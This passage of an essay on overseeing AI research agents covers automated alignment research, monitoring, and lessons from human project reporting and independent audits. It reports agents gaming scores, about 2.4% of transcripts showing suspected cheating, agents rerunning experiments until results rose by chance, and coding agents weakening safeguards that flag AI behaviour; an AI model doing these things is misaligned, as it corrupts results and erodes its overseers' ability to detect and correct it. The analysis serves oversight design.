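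Researchers seem to value the agents highly even when they don't trust the agents' judgement. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop" (low-quality machine-made output). Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

But surveys like this one are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

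Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and that some of the ratings behind the figure come from Claude. METR's outside assessment, which used internal data and staff interviews, comes closest to checking this figure. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI was speeding up development mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

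### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has also run research projects in which agents chose the ideas, and these are closer to the example project. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first, from April. The problem was how to train a strong model on a much weaker model's answers. A method scores 0 if the strong model is no better than the weak one after training, and 1 if it does as well as it could.

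Two researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then took over. They shared findings on a forum and sent their ideas to a server that returned a score. They reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

A report that opened with "0.97 against 0.23" would be accurate, but the follow-up results were less impressive. On tasks the agents had not seen, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

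Anthropic notes that this last trial used one idea and a simple way of scoring, so its result may be weak evidence about automated research in general. But it is the project's most relevant result for a director deciding whether to build a method into the company's next large model. Anthropic says the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given, and recommends letting them test on several datasets. The director in the example could ask for run 143's score on a second set of questions that the agents had never seen.

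Anthropic also found that requiring the agents to propose ideas, then write a plan, then write code badly hurt their progress. This is awkward for supervisors, because fixed stages give them convenient points to review the work. If the result holds elsewhere, a company would do better to standardise the log and the report and let the agents decide the order of the work. A little direction did help, in the form of different starting points. Without them, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. A large number of runs can therefore cover a narrow range of ideas, and a reader who sees only the total wouldn't know.

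Some agents tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. The team detected and disqualified these entries. Anthropic concluded that automated research needs scoring that agents can't tamper with, and people who inspect the methods as well as the results.

In August Anthropic applied the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and tried again. A separate monitoring agent read every method before it ran and enforced the rules, including a ban on methods that damaged a model's other abilities. Across the ten problems, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

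This is stronger evidence than the April result. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which luck in picking the highest score would not explain. They also came close to working in production. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Still, Anthropic measured all of this with benchmarks, and it acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

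The impression readers get from the comparison with people depends on which figures a report puts first. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, while proposals by six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20%. But in one run the agents made more than 150 attempts and saw the score each time, whereas the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing a result. Claude's best method also did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic says the figures are less a direct comparison than an argument for having people refine the methods Claude finds.

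### Cheating that a monitor can see

Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts from the August project, and it found suspected cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. At the same rate, about five of the 200 runs in the example project would be suspect. Even five could matter a lot, because a run that cheats successfully scores high and is therefore likely to become the headline result.

The figure of 39 also includes only what the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but says this might not be true of future models. A principal who read "suspected cheating in 2.4% of transcripts" would also need to know what the monitor could see and how its makers had tested it.

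Agents can also interfere with monitoring. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in an incident report of 20 October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. When agents write much of a company's code, they may be working on the systems that monitor them. Someone outside the project should therefore confirm that the monitor ran unchanged for the whole period a report covers.

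### 936 agents that review each other

Outside the companies, the largest study of agents doing research was led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, and Maier describes it in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026). Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 papers and posted them to a shared preprint server, a site for papers not yet formally reviewed. People chose the topics, budgets and hardware, but they were not supposed to write code or edit the papers.

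The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to their output files. When other agents recomputed the main findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This shows that agents can record provenance on a large scale as they work, which is much easier than reconstructing it afterwards. Rechecking took little compute here because most of the experiments used fairly small language models. A company could recompute a score from saved files just as easily, but repeating a large training run would be harder.

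Agents also corrected themselves in public. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents did so before publication, 32 times in total, often within hours of posting a headline claim. This is encouraging, but someone who read the original claim and then stayed away for three months would not know it had been corrected. Similarly, OpenAI released its mathematical results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others the same day, as The Rundown AI reports. A periodic report should therefore list what has changed since the previous one, including claims that the agents have withdrawn.

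Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Agents seem willing to report negative results when positive ones bring no extra credit. But in 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they wrongly treated this as proof that no effect existed.

Suppose a change in the example project truly improves accuracy by 0.4 points, and the agents run it ten times. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so the test would miss the improvement about three times in four. When that happens, the agents can accurately report that they found no significant effect in ten runs, but it would be false to report that the change does not work.

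One of the laboratories also founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the revisions disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, itself an agent, wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If a company's AI reviewer marks down every report that admits a limitation, anyone who wants the project to continue has a reason to leave the limitation out.

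The editor did better when it read the code. Within 15 minutes it found a mismatch between the code and the claims in each of three submissions. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper, found that test answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 they had called minor. A director therefore can't rely on the reviewer's label to decide which criticisms to follow up, at least when a decision depends on the result.

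Agreement between AI reviewers is also weaker evidence than it looks. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier notes that agents from the same model family shared blind spots. Three approving reviews from copies of one model may therefore be little better evidence than a single approving review.

### How a biology laboratory checks its agents

The agents in the 936-agent study were better at checking numbers than at judging what the numbers meant. Passi and Singh (2026) found the same difficulty among human scientists at a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy*, their study published in July by the research institute Data & Society, describes how the staff audit finished work, monitor an analysis for signs of trouble and steer agents with instructions.

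In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group. The output was tidy and the final values were within the permitted margin, so the team at first thought the agent had succeeded. A review of its steps showed that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group. The values were acceptable only because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

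Software that traces numbers to their sources would probably not have caught this, because the values came from the agent's analysis. Someone had to know that the laboratory always calculates per fly to catch it.

Finding such a step in the record can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking the agents to explain their work afterwards is a poor substitute for reading the record, because their explanations are often incomplete or wrong. Passi and Singh would prefer a report in which the reader can click on any part of a result and see the steps that produced it.

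Ryo, the laboratory's lead researcher, monitors the work using a few cues that someone who knows flies can check at a glance. One task was to decide when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. Left and right legs alternate, so two lines plotting their positions should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has already gone wrong with the data.

The example project could have a similar cue. If the agents regularly reran the unchanged method, its scores should average about 70.0%. An average of 74% would suggest a fault in the scoring, and a director could spot it in seconds.

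Such cues can miss errors that leave the results looking plausible. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs, and the plot still looks plausible. There is also little evidence on live monitoring, even here, because the staff set a task, let the agent run, and examine the outputs and logs afterwards rather than watch it continuously.

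The staff disagreed about how much to tell an agent in advance. Short instructions let the agent choose the method, which exposes its mistaken assumptions. Detailed instructions may "smuggle a solution" into the task, as the project's supervisor put it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones. Anyone judging how capable the agents are therefore needs to see their instructions. For example, "the agents discovered that a slower learning speed helps" is much weaker evidence of their ability if a researcher had told them to try it.

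This was one laboratory testing agents on tasks for which the staff already knew what a good answer looked like. New research has no reference answer, so a wrong method that gives a plausible result should be harder to notice. Even though the staff were looking for faults, they at first accepted the analysis of a single fly.

Passi and Singh conclude that companies often make a person responsible for an agent without giving them the means to supervise it. When something fails, that person becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for what they could not have prevented. Passi and Singh want organisations to state who may stop an agent, demand a rerun or inspect its logs, and to give those people time, training and the relevant expertise.

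### Where oversight may weaken

Most of the checks described so far depend on features of current AI systems that could change. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. It concludes that current techniques largely work on today's systems but depend on conditions that are likely to weaken, and that newer techniques are not yet mature enough to compensate.

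Overseers can observe a model's internal computations, its written reasoning, its actions and its messages to other agents. UK AISI identifies more than twenty ways this access could become less useful. One is already visible, as the most advanced models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Developers might also adopt designs in which models reason without writing anything down, which would remove the evidence that Anthropic's search for cheating mainly relied on.

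The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant, and about whether developers could prevent harm by monitoring only agents' actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones. Some also doubted that honesty learned in training would carry over to real use, a concern that applies to confession training. Interviews can't settle these questions, but the disagreement is a reason not to build a reporting system around any single technique.

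UK AISI also warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties it depends on. A principal is especially likely to miss such a loss. If a monitor flagged 40 transcripts last quarter and 10 this quarter, the agents may be behaving better, or the monitor may be missing more problems. To help distinguish the two, the company could plant a known number of faults each quarter and report how many of them the monitor caught, along with the number of flags.

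## How managers report to executives and boards

Research on how honestly people report to their bosses has mostly relied on asking them. A company can plant faults to test a monitor, but it can hardly create a disaster to test whether its managers admit it. Much of this research concerns software projects, which often run far over budget and whose progress executives can't see from outside. Official inquiries into failed projects provide another kind of evidence, because investigators can compare what the people at the top heard with what the staff knew at the time.

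### How often managers slant their reports

*The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) estimates that managers bias about 60% of status reports, and that the bias is at least twice as likely to make a project look better as worse. Of 100 reports, roughly 40 or more would be too optimistic, 20 or fewer too pessimistic, and 40 unbiased.

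*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), an article for executives, presents the 60% figure as a finding from the records of 56 experienced project managers. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) is more cautious. It says that the work grew out of a simulation model that drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 managers, and that the figure applies to high-risk projects. By that account, nobody compared real reports with the true state of the projects, so 60% is only a rough estimate.

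*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) separates two reasons why a report can be wrong. A manager can misjudge the project, which the paper calls error, or describe it as better than they believe it to be, which it calls bias. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of 100 projects are in trouble, that managers judge their projects correctly 80% of the time, and that when they think a project is in trouble, they report it as fine 40% of the time. Executives will hear that about 16 of the 30 troubled projects are fine, and about one in five of the "fine" reports they receive will be wrong. If every manager reported honestly, about one in ten would still be wrong because of error.

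Agents' reports contain both errors and bias. Fable 5's faulty completion check was an error, while its scant mention of its reruns looks more like bias. Better checking tools help with errors, but reducing bias probably also means changing what the reporter gains by looking successful.

Surveys tell us more about when managers slant their reports than about how often. Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009) asked 561 project managers how they had reported to the executive in charge of a recent project. Managers reported more selectively when the executive had more power over them, when they trusted the executive less and when the executive communicated badly. *Biased project status reports* (2009), a survey of 91 professionals who worked on government computer systems, found more bias in projects that were large, important and weakly controlled. A company's most ambitious AI projects are likely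 to be large and important, and may also be weakly controlled.

*The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Smith and Thompson, 2005) also found that better reporting went with better project results, both among people who send status reports and among people who receive them. But the surveys relied on people's own accounts. Managers may be reluctant to admit that they misled their boss, and people whose projects failed may remember the reports as worse than they were. Failing projects may also lead to poor reports, rather than poor reports leading to failure.

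### Why bad news stays at the bottom

Most of the early experiments gave people a description of a troubled software project and asked whether they would report the problem. People may be less willing to report a real problem than they say, but some of the differences between groups are still informative. According to *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, people were less willing to report a problem if they thought it was their own fault, or if there was still time to fix it. One auditor interviewed by Keil and colleagues described the reasoning as "I can overcome this problem, so I won't report it this month".

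This is often sensible, because most small problems do go away, and an executive who was told about all of them would soon stop reading the reports. But a manager who always expects a solution within a month can put off reporting bad news for years. A member of a state oversight board complained about one such team, whose analysis, contract and repair were always due the next month and never arrived.

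Some people keep quiet about problems because they have seen others punished for speaking up. One interviewee in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* wrote many reports and raised the alarm as far up as possible. The company thanked the interviewee over lunch and ended the job. In a survey of about 250 people on state government projects, those who were more ambitious in their careers or more willing to take risks were more likely to misreport. People misreported less in workplaces governed by rules and professional codes than in workplaces where everyone looked after themselves.

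The same research suggests that putting a senior executive in charge of a major project makes the reports on it worse, although consultants have recommended the practice for decades because it helps projects get money and attention. Project managers said they would be less willing to tell the truth about a project that a senior manager had repeatedly championed, and one called telling the truth in that situation "career suicide". If the director of research in the example project had persuaded the board to pay for the 200 runs, the supervising researcher would have a good reason to describe run 143 generously.

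The article recommends that project managers also report to a separate project office, whose head acts as a mentor and has less power over their careers. It also suggests pairing a powerful sponsor with a powerful project manager. Both ideas fit the survey results, but the article did not test either arrangement.

### When auditors press harder

Another response to slanted reports is to send in auditors. Keil and colleagues spent ten months studying nine computer projects in one US state, where an oversight board could cut off a project's money. They held 118 interviews with 95 people. When they chose the projects, the board rated eight of them "green", meaning routine, and one "yellow". They found some misreporting in eight of the nine.

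Managers sometimes made plainly false claims, such as reporting unfinished work as complete, but often they left things out or made them hard to find. The auditors were uncomfortable with the word "lying", and one said the managers "aren't lying, just withholding". The middle column of the table gives examples from the state, and the last column gives imagined equivalents from the example project.

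| Tactic | In the state's projects | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bury the problem | Training dates that could not fit before the deadline appeared in the monthly report, but not as a risk | All 200 scores are in an appendix, and the text mentions only run 143 |
| Relabel spending | A project reported $500,000 as the cost of data records and spent much of it on hardware | Computing time for reruns appears as "maintenance" |
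| Shrink the product | Each release came out on time with less in it than promised | A planned test on five sets of questions becomes a test on two |
| Report the plan as fact | Managers reported contractors at $60 an hour whatever they cost | The report gives ten planned repeats as ten completed ones |
| Stay under the limit | Agencies split projects so that each fell below the $500,000 threshold for review | A large experiment becomes several small ones that need no approval |

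Readers would have trouble noticing most of these without the original plan, which is another reason to write the plan down before the work starts and keep it where the reporter can't revise it.

Auditing also made some managers less open. The largest project that Keil and colleagues describe had cost more than $25 million over five years and was running in only three counties. Its managers felt that the oversight board humiliated them in public meetings, so they began answering only the exact question they were asked. An auditor once asked whether there was a schedule showing which counties would come next. The team had decided the order but not the dates, so the manager said no. The auditors concluded that the team had no plan and asked for more information, which the team resented. Keil and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing cycle of distrust and saw the whole cycle in five projects.

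Their study doesn't show that audits increase misreporting overall, because it had no comparison group of unaudited projects. Randomised trials of auditing in other fields are better suited to that question. The public meetings may also have made relations worse than they would be inside a company. In the one project without misreporting, the auditors angered the managers by insisting on attending its monthly meetings and reviewing its contract requirements. But the two sides then spent time agreeing on what the reports should contain, and Keil and colleagues think this is why the reporting was honest.

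The auditors kept a list of more than 100 checks that they wouldn't show to the agencies because they feared managers would write their reports to fit it. They did tell the researchers about some warning signs, including reports that arrive at the last minute, date ranges in place of dates, and a final deadline that stays the same while all the dates before it slip. A director can check for the last of these in a few minutes by comparing this quarter's report with the previous one.

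### Warnings that executives ignore

Even when bad news gets through, it may have no effect. In late March 2013, outside consultants warned of many of the problems that later affected HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website. Some senior White House officials were briefed on the warning in April. According to members of Congress, Congress was still being told in September that the $630 million project was on track. The site opened on 1 October and barely worked for weeks.

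Researchers call this the deaf effect. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* cites a study of three failed Canadian projects in which staff tried unsuccessfully to alert people with the power to stop the work. Auditors in another study said that executives often played down or ignored their reports. People who lack an auditor's official reason to deliver bad news find it even harder to be heard.

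For *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) ran a role-playing experiment in which 60 students read a negative report on a project and information about the person who wrote it. The students took the warning more seriously if they found the writer credible, and the writer's gender also made a difference. People would probably take a correct warning less seriously if it came from an AI monitor known for false alarms.

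In two more experiments, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016, *Collaborative partner or opponent*) found that people who saw the messenger as a partner judged the warning more relevant and the risk higher, and were less willing to continue the project. Seeing the messenger as a partner made less difference when the description of the choice emphasised losses instead of gains.

Making auditors friendlier is risky because a reviewer who works closely with a team and depends on its goodwill may find fewer faults to warn about. NASA had safety staff in a similar position before it lost the space shuttle Columbia.

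### Columbia

The failures of Columbia, Crossrail and the Boeing 737 MAX are well documented because projects that fail get long public inquiries, while those whose optimistic reports prove accurate do not. The three cases can show how a warning got lost, but not how often the same kind of report informed executives and boards correctly.

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers worried about damage and wanted better pictures. According to Spaceflight Now, which published the investigators' text, none of the camera sites on the ground had a clear view of the impact. The engineers instead estimated the damage with a computer model and presented the results in slides to the people supporting the flight.

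The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) included in its report Edward Tufte's analysis of the most important slide. Tufte is a specialist in the presentation of evidence. The slide's title suggested that the test data erred on the side of caution. The slide mentioned only near the bottom that the foam might be 640 times larger than the pieces used in the tests behind the model. The model therefore could predict almost nothing about a piece that size, and Tufte proposed a title that made this clear. The slide also spread 11 simple sentences over six levels of headings and bullet points, so the layout did little to help readers find the one that mattered.

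Columbia's flight managers heard that there was no safety issue. They did not obtain pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The investigators found that the information available during the flight had been enough to work out what damage the foam had done.

Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, wrote that "serious analysis requires serious tools". A written page would have been better than the slide, but it might not have saved the crew, because a reader who already believes that nothing is wrong can miss the important line on a well-written page too. Foam had hit shuttles many times before without destroying one, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem, a view that each safe landing seemed to confirm.

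NASA also had a safety organisation whose job was to question such beliefs, and the investigators were surprised by how little it had done. An *independent check* is verification by someone the party being checked does not choose, pay or direct. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle programme paid for its own safety work, and its budget determined how much it could "buy" from the safety office at each space centre. The safety experts' livelihoods therefore depended on the people they were supposed to oversee. One official represented the space centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety matters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. In meetings, safety staff could either approve the engineers' analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information than they did.

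NASA had repeatedly been advised to make its safety oversight independent. A commission recommended an independent safety office after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Government auditors found in 1990 that the new arrangement was still not independent, largely because of who paid for it, and a 1999 review reached a similar conclusion. In 2002, a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for a launch, so that it could stop a launch.

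But independence alone wouldn't have been enough. In 1996, an outside advisory panel that Congress had set up in 1967 reviewed a major change in NASA's contracts and found no unacceptable risk. After several near-accidents, the 1999 review found that cost-cutting was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk.

Nobody at NASA put the separate risks together either. The shuttle programme kept a list of 5,396 hazards, but from 2001 its contractor had to analyse hazards only one subsystem at a time. In the example project, accurate notes on each of the 200 runs could leave the same gap. If every run used the same faulty scoring program, no single note would reveal the fault, and it would be missed unless someone had the job of looking at all the notes together.

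### Crossrail

Crossrail, now called the Elizabeth line, is a railway under central London. Its sponsors, the British government's transport department and Transport for London (TfL), announced in 2010 that the central section would open in December 2018. They agreed £14.8 billion for the work and gave a separate company, Crossrail Ltd, a lot of freedom to carry it out.

*Completing Crossrail* (2019), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, traces Crossrail's problems to 2015. The fixed opening date dominated decisions from then on. To meet it, Crossrail Ltd did many jobs at the same time that would normally be done one after another, which increased the risk of delay. Global Construction Review reports that the expected cost of one contract, for track and systems in the tunnels, rose from £532 million to £956 million between February 2017 and December 2018.

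The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, found that some officers at Crossrail and TfL had tried to warn about the risks to the opening date, but that their superiors listened to the positive messages from Crossrail's executives. It accused TfL's commissioner of playing the risks down, which he denied. Crossrail Ltd announced the delay at the end of August 2018, less than four months before the planned opening. By spring 2019 the available funding had grown by £2.8 billion, and the central section opened in May 2022.

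Crossrail's sponsors had too little information and too little power to intervene. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were unable to stem Crossrail chaos after handing power to bosses* quotes the auditors' finding that the sponsors had "few effective contractual levers". Better reports would not have given them more power. A research director who can only approve or cancel a whole project has the same problem, and may well let one continue when it needs a two-week pause.

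Crossrail also illustrates the state auditors' warning sign about final deadlines. A report that measures progress against an opening date looks reassuring as long as everyone agrees to keep that date. A director could instead ask each quarter for the probability of finishing on time and compare it with the previous quarter's, because a fall from 80% to 50% would be hard to present as steady progress.

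### Boeing and the duty to ask

Directors sometimes defend themselves after a disaster by saying that nobody told them about the problem. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have become less willing to accept this defense when the directors had not arranged to be kept informed.

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 Delaware Supreme Court case, arose from a 2015 listeria outbreak in which three people died after products from the ice cream maker Blue Bell were contaminated. The shareholder who sued alleged that managers had received worrying test results for years, but that the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring the company's central risks, and must then pay attention to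 what it produces. Food safety is clearly one of those risks for a company that sells only ice cream.

The duty is modest. Directors who have a reporting system and pay attention to its reports can still make a bad decision without breaking the law, and shareholders who sue over this duty usually lose. But a board can no longer safely leave it to managers to decide when to report a grave risk.

In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors. Flight-control software on the company's 737 MAX could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. In 2016 the aircraft's chief technical pilot told a colleague that the software was behaving wildly in a simulator. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly, and heard from managers only when the managers chose to report, usually with good news or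 business news.

A *trigger* is an event, defined in advance, that requires an immediate report outside the regular schedule. For an aircraft maker, a fatal crash is an obvious trigger, and the report should come from someone other than the managers responsible for the aircraft. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Boeing's directors first discussed the crash as a group more than three weeks later, on an optional phone call. They accepted the managers' view that the model was safe, and it kept flying until a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

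The judge had to assume at this stage that the shareholders' account was true, although much of it drew on Boeing's own documents. The two sides settled for $237.5 million, so the account was never tested at trial. The case is therefore better evidence of what the law expects from a board than of exactly what Boeing's directors knew.

### What organisations changed afterwards

Boeing's board created a permanent committee on aerospace safety in 2019, which put the subject regularly on its agenda. It also set up a new safety organisation that reports to both the committee and senior managers. The settlement added an ombudsperson with whom employees who do inspection work for the regulator can raise concerns. In 2003, NASA opened a centre whose engineers run their own tests on problems in its programmes.

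These changes give the people at the top regular reports on the gravest risks, more ways to hear from staff below the chief executive, and advice from someone the project's managers don't control. In the example project, the director would see a fixed item every quarter on any tampering with the tests or the monitor, even when there was nothing to report. The director would also talk, without the project's supervisor in the room, to the researcher who maintains the run log, and would have someone from another team read part of the log and write to the director separately.

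It is hard to tell how well such changes work. In January 2024, more than four years after Boeing's board set up its safety committee, a panel blew off the side of a 737 MAX in flight. The following month, a group of experts working for the American aviation regulator reported that Boeing's senior managers and other staff viewed the company's safety culture differently. A committee can receive a safety report every quarter and still not learn what people on the factory floor think. The accident doesn't prove that the reforms were useless, since nobody knows what would have happened without them.

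### How much of this applies to agents

The most common explanation for employees' silence about bad news is fear for their careers. AI agents have no careers to protect, which may already make them more candid than many project managers. In the shadow evaluations, the agents admitted in their final reports that their own reviewer would reject their papers, which few ambitious employees would volunteer to the executive who pays for their work.

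Agents can still face pressure to succeed. InnovationEval gave them a score to raise, and they reran their experiments until the score rose by chance. Training could also produce something like the cycle of distrust, even if the agents feel no resentment. If a company penalises the misreporting that its auditors catch, and the agents learn to avoid whatever the auditors look for, then both will behave much as the auditors and managers did in the state government. Those managers could meet the auditors and agree on what an honest report was. The equivalent for agents would be precise written instructions on reporting, which seem to have helped in some experiments but did not prevent most of the faults.

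The findings on people apply directly to everyone between the agents and the board. A supervising researcher may have promised results to get the computing power, and an executive may have told the board that the programme was the company's best hope. Both would then have a reason to soften an agent's frank note about a failure before passing it on. Sending the director the original note along with the summary would make that riskier.

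Agents could make supervising researchers more honest about bad news, because the researchers can nearly always blame the agents. In a study that compared Americans with South Koreans, the Americans were more willing to report bad news when they could blame an outside supplier, but the South Koreans showed no such effect. Supervisors also lose this excuse if their company holds them responsible for everything the agents do, as Passi and Singh fear many companies will.

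A director can also ignore a candid report. In the example project, an agent might state on page one that run 143's result is probably luck, and the director, who has already told the board about a breakthrough, might approve the method anyway. Each quarterly report could therefore begin with the previous quarter's warnings and the director's written response to each. Later reviewers could then see which warnings the director received and what the director did about them.

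## What audits and clinical trials show about independent checks

Two field experiments on auditing give much better evidence of how much independent checks help than the inquiries into Columbia, Crossrail and Boeing. Economists used a lottery to decide which factories in India and villages in Indonesia would face stricter audits, so later differences between the groups were probably due to the audits. The inquiries had no such comparison, because nobody ran the same project with and without an independent check. Medical research has developed checks that suit long experiments better, but most of the evidence for them compares studies that also differed in other ways.

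### Auditors chosen by the people they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. The rules limit how many factories a team can audit and for how many years in a row. An auditor caught filing a false report can lose its licence.

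Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards did little. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping measurements. To find the true pollution levels, the team hired engineering colleges to make unannounced visits and measure the same pollutants in the same places. About 10% of the colleges' readings were just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with about 37% of the auditors' readings. About 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

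The team randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system. In the other, the team assigned each factory an auditor by lottery and paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. The colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

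False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't simply be the result of better firms joining the new system.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the factories under the new system, though capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports changed factories' behavior mainly where a bad report was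 likely to have consequences.

The team introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus helped. But the bonus started at the same time for every auditor in the new system, so no group had the other changes without it that year. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still do no work. Rechecks alone would be less effective if auditors could still win customers with a reputation for leniency.

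A research team that picks its own AI reviewer is in the same position as the factories. It can try several reviewers and quote the most favorable review, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did. In the example project, the director could choose the reviewer at random, pay for it from a budget that the project doesn't control, and have someone else redo one in five of the reviewer's checks.

Reviewers could also look across many projects for a pattern like the cluster of readings just below the limit. Suppose a company continues any project that gains at least 1 point of accuracy. If many teams report gains of 1.0 to 1.2 points and hardly any report 0.8 to 1.0, some teams are probably adjusting their results.

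### Making an audit certain

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money, typically about $8,800 per village. A village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told 283 of them, chosen by lottery, that auditors would definitely come and read out their findings at a public meeting.

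To estimate how much money disappeared, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Other staff surveyed local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken's team also built four short test roads to learn how much material goes missing without theft. The gap between a village's reported spending and the team's estimate of its true spending was 27.7% in the villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in those certain of an audit.

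The estimated reduction of about 8 percentage points is somewhat uncertain. For the roads alone, the estimate ranges from 5 to 8.5 points depending on the statistical method, and the lowest could be due to chance. When the accounts include the accompanying drains and walls, the estimate is steadier, at about 9 points.

About the same amount went missing in villages audited during construction as in those audited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected. The result may therefore carry over to supervising researchers, but not to agents that don't anticipate an audit.

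The Indonesian auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, usually that officials had not followed a procedure or lacked receipts, but they seldom had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. The chance of punishment therefore stayed low even when an audit was certain, which may be why a fifth of the money still disappeared. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years and had more to lose from a bad report.

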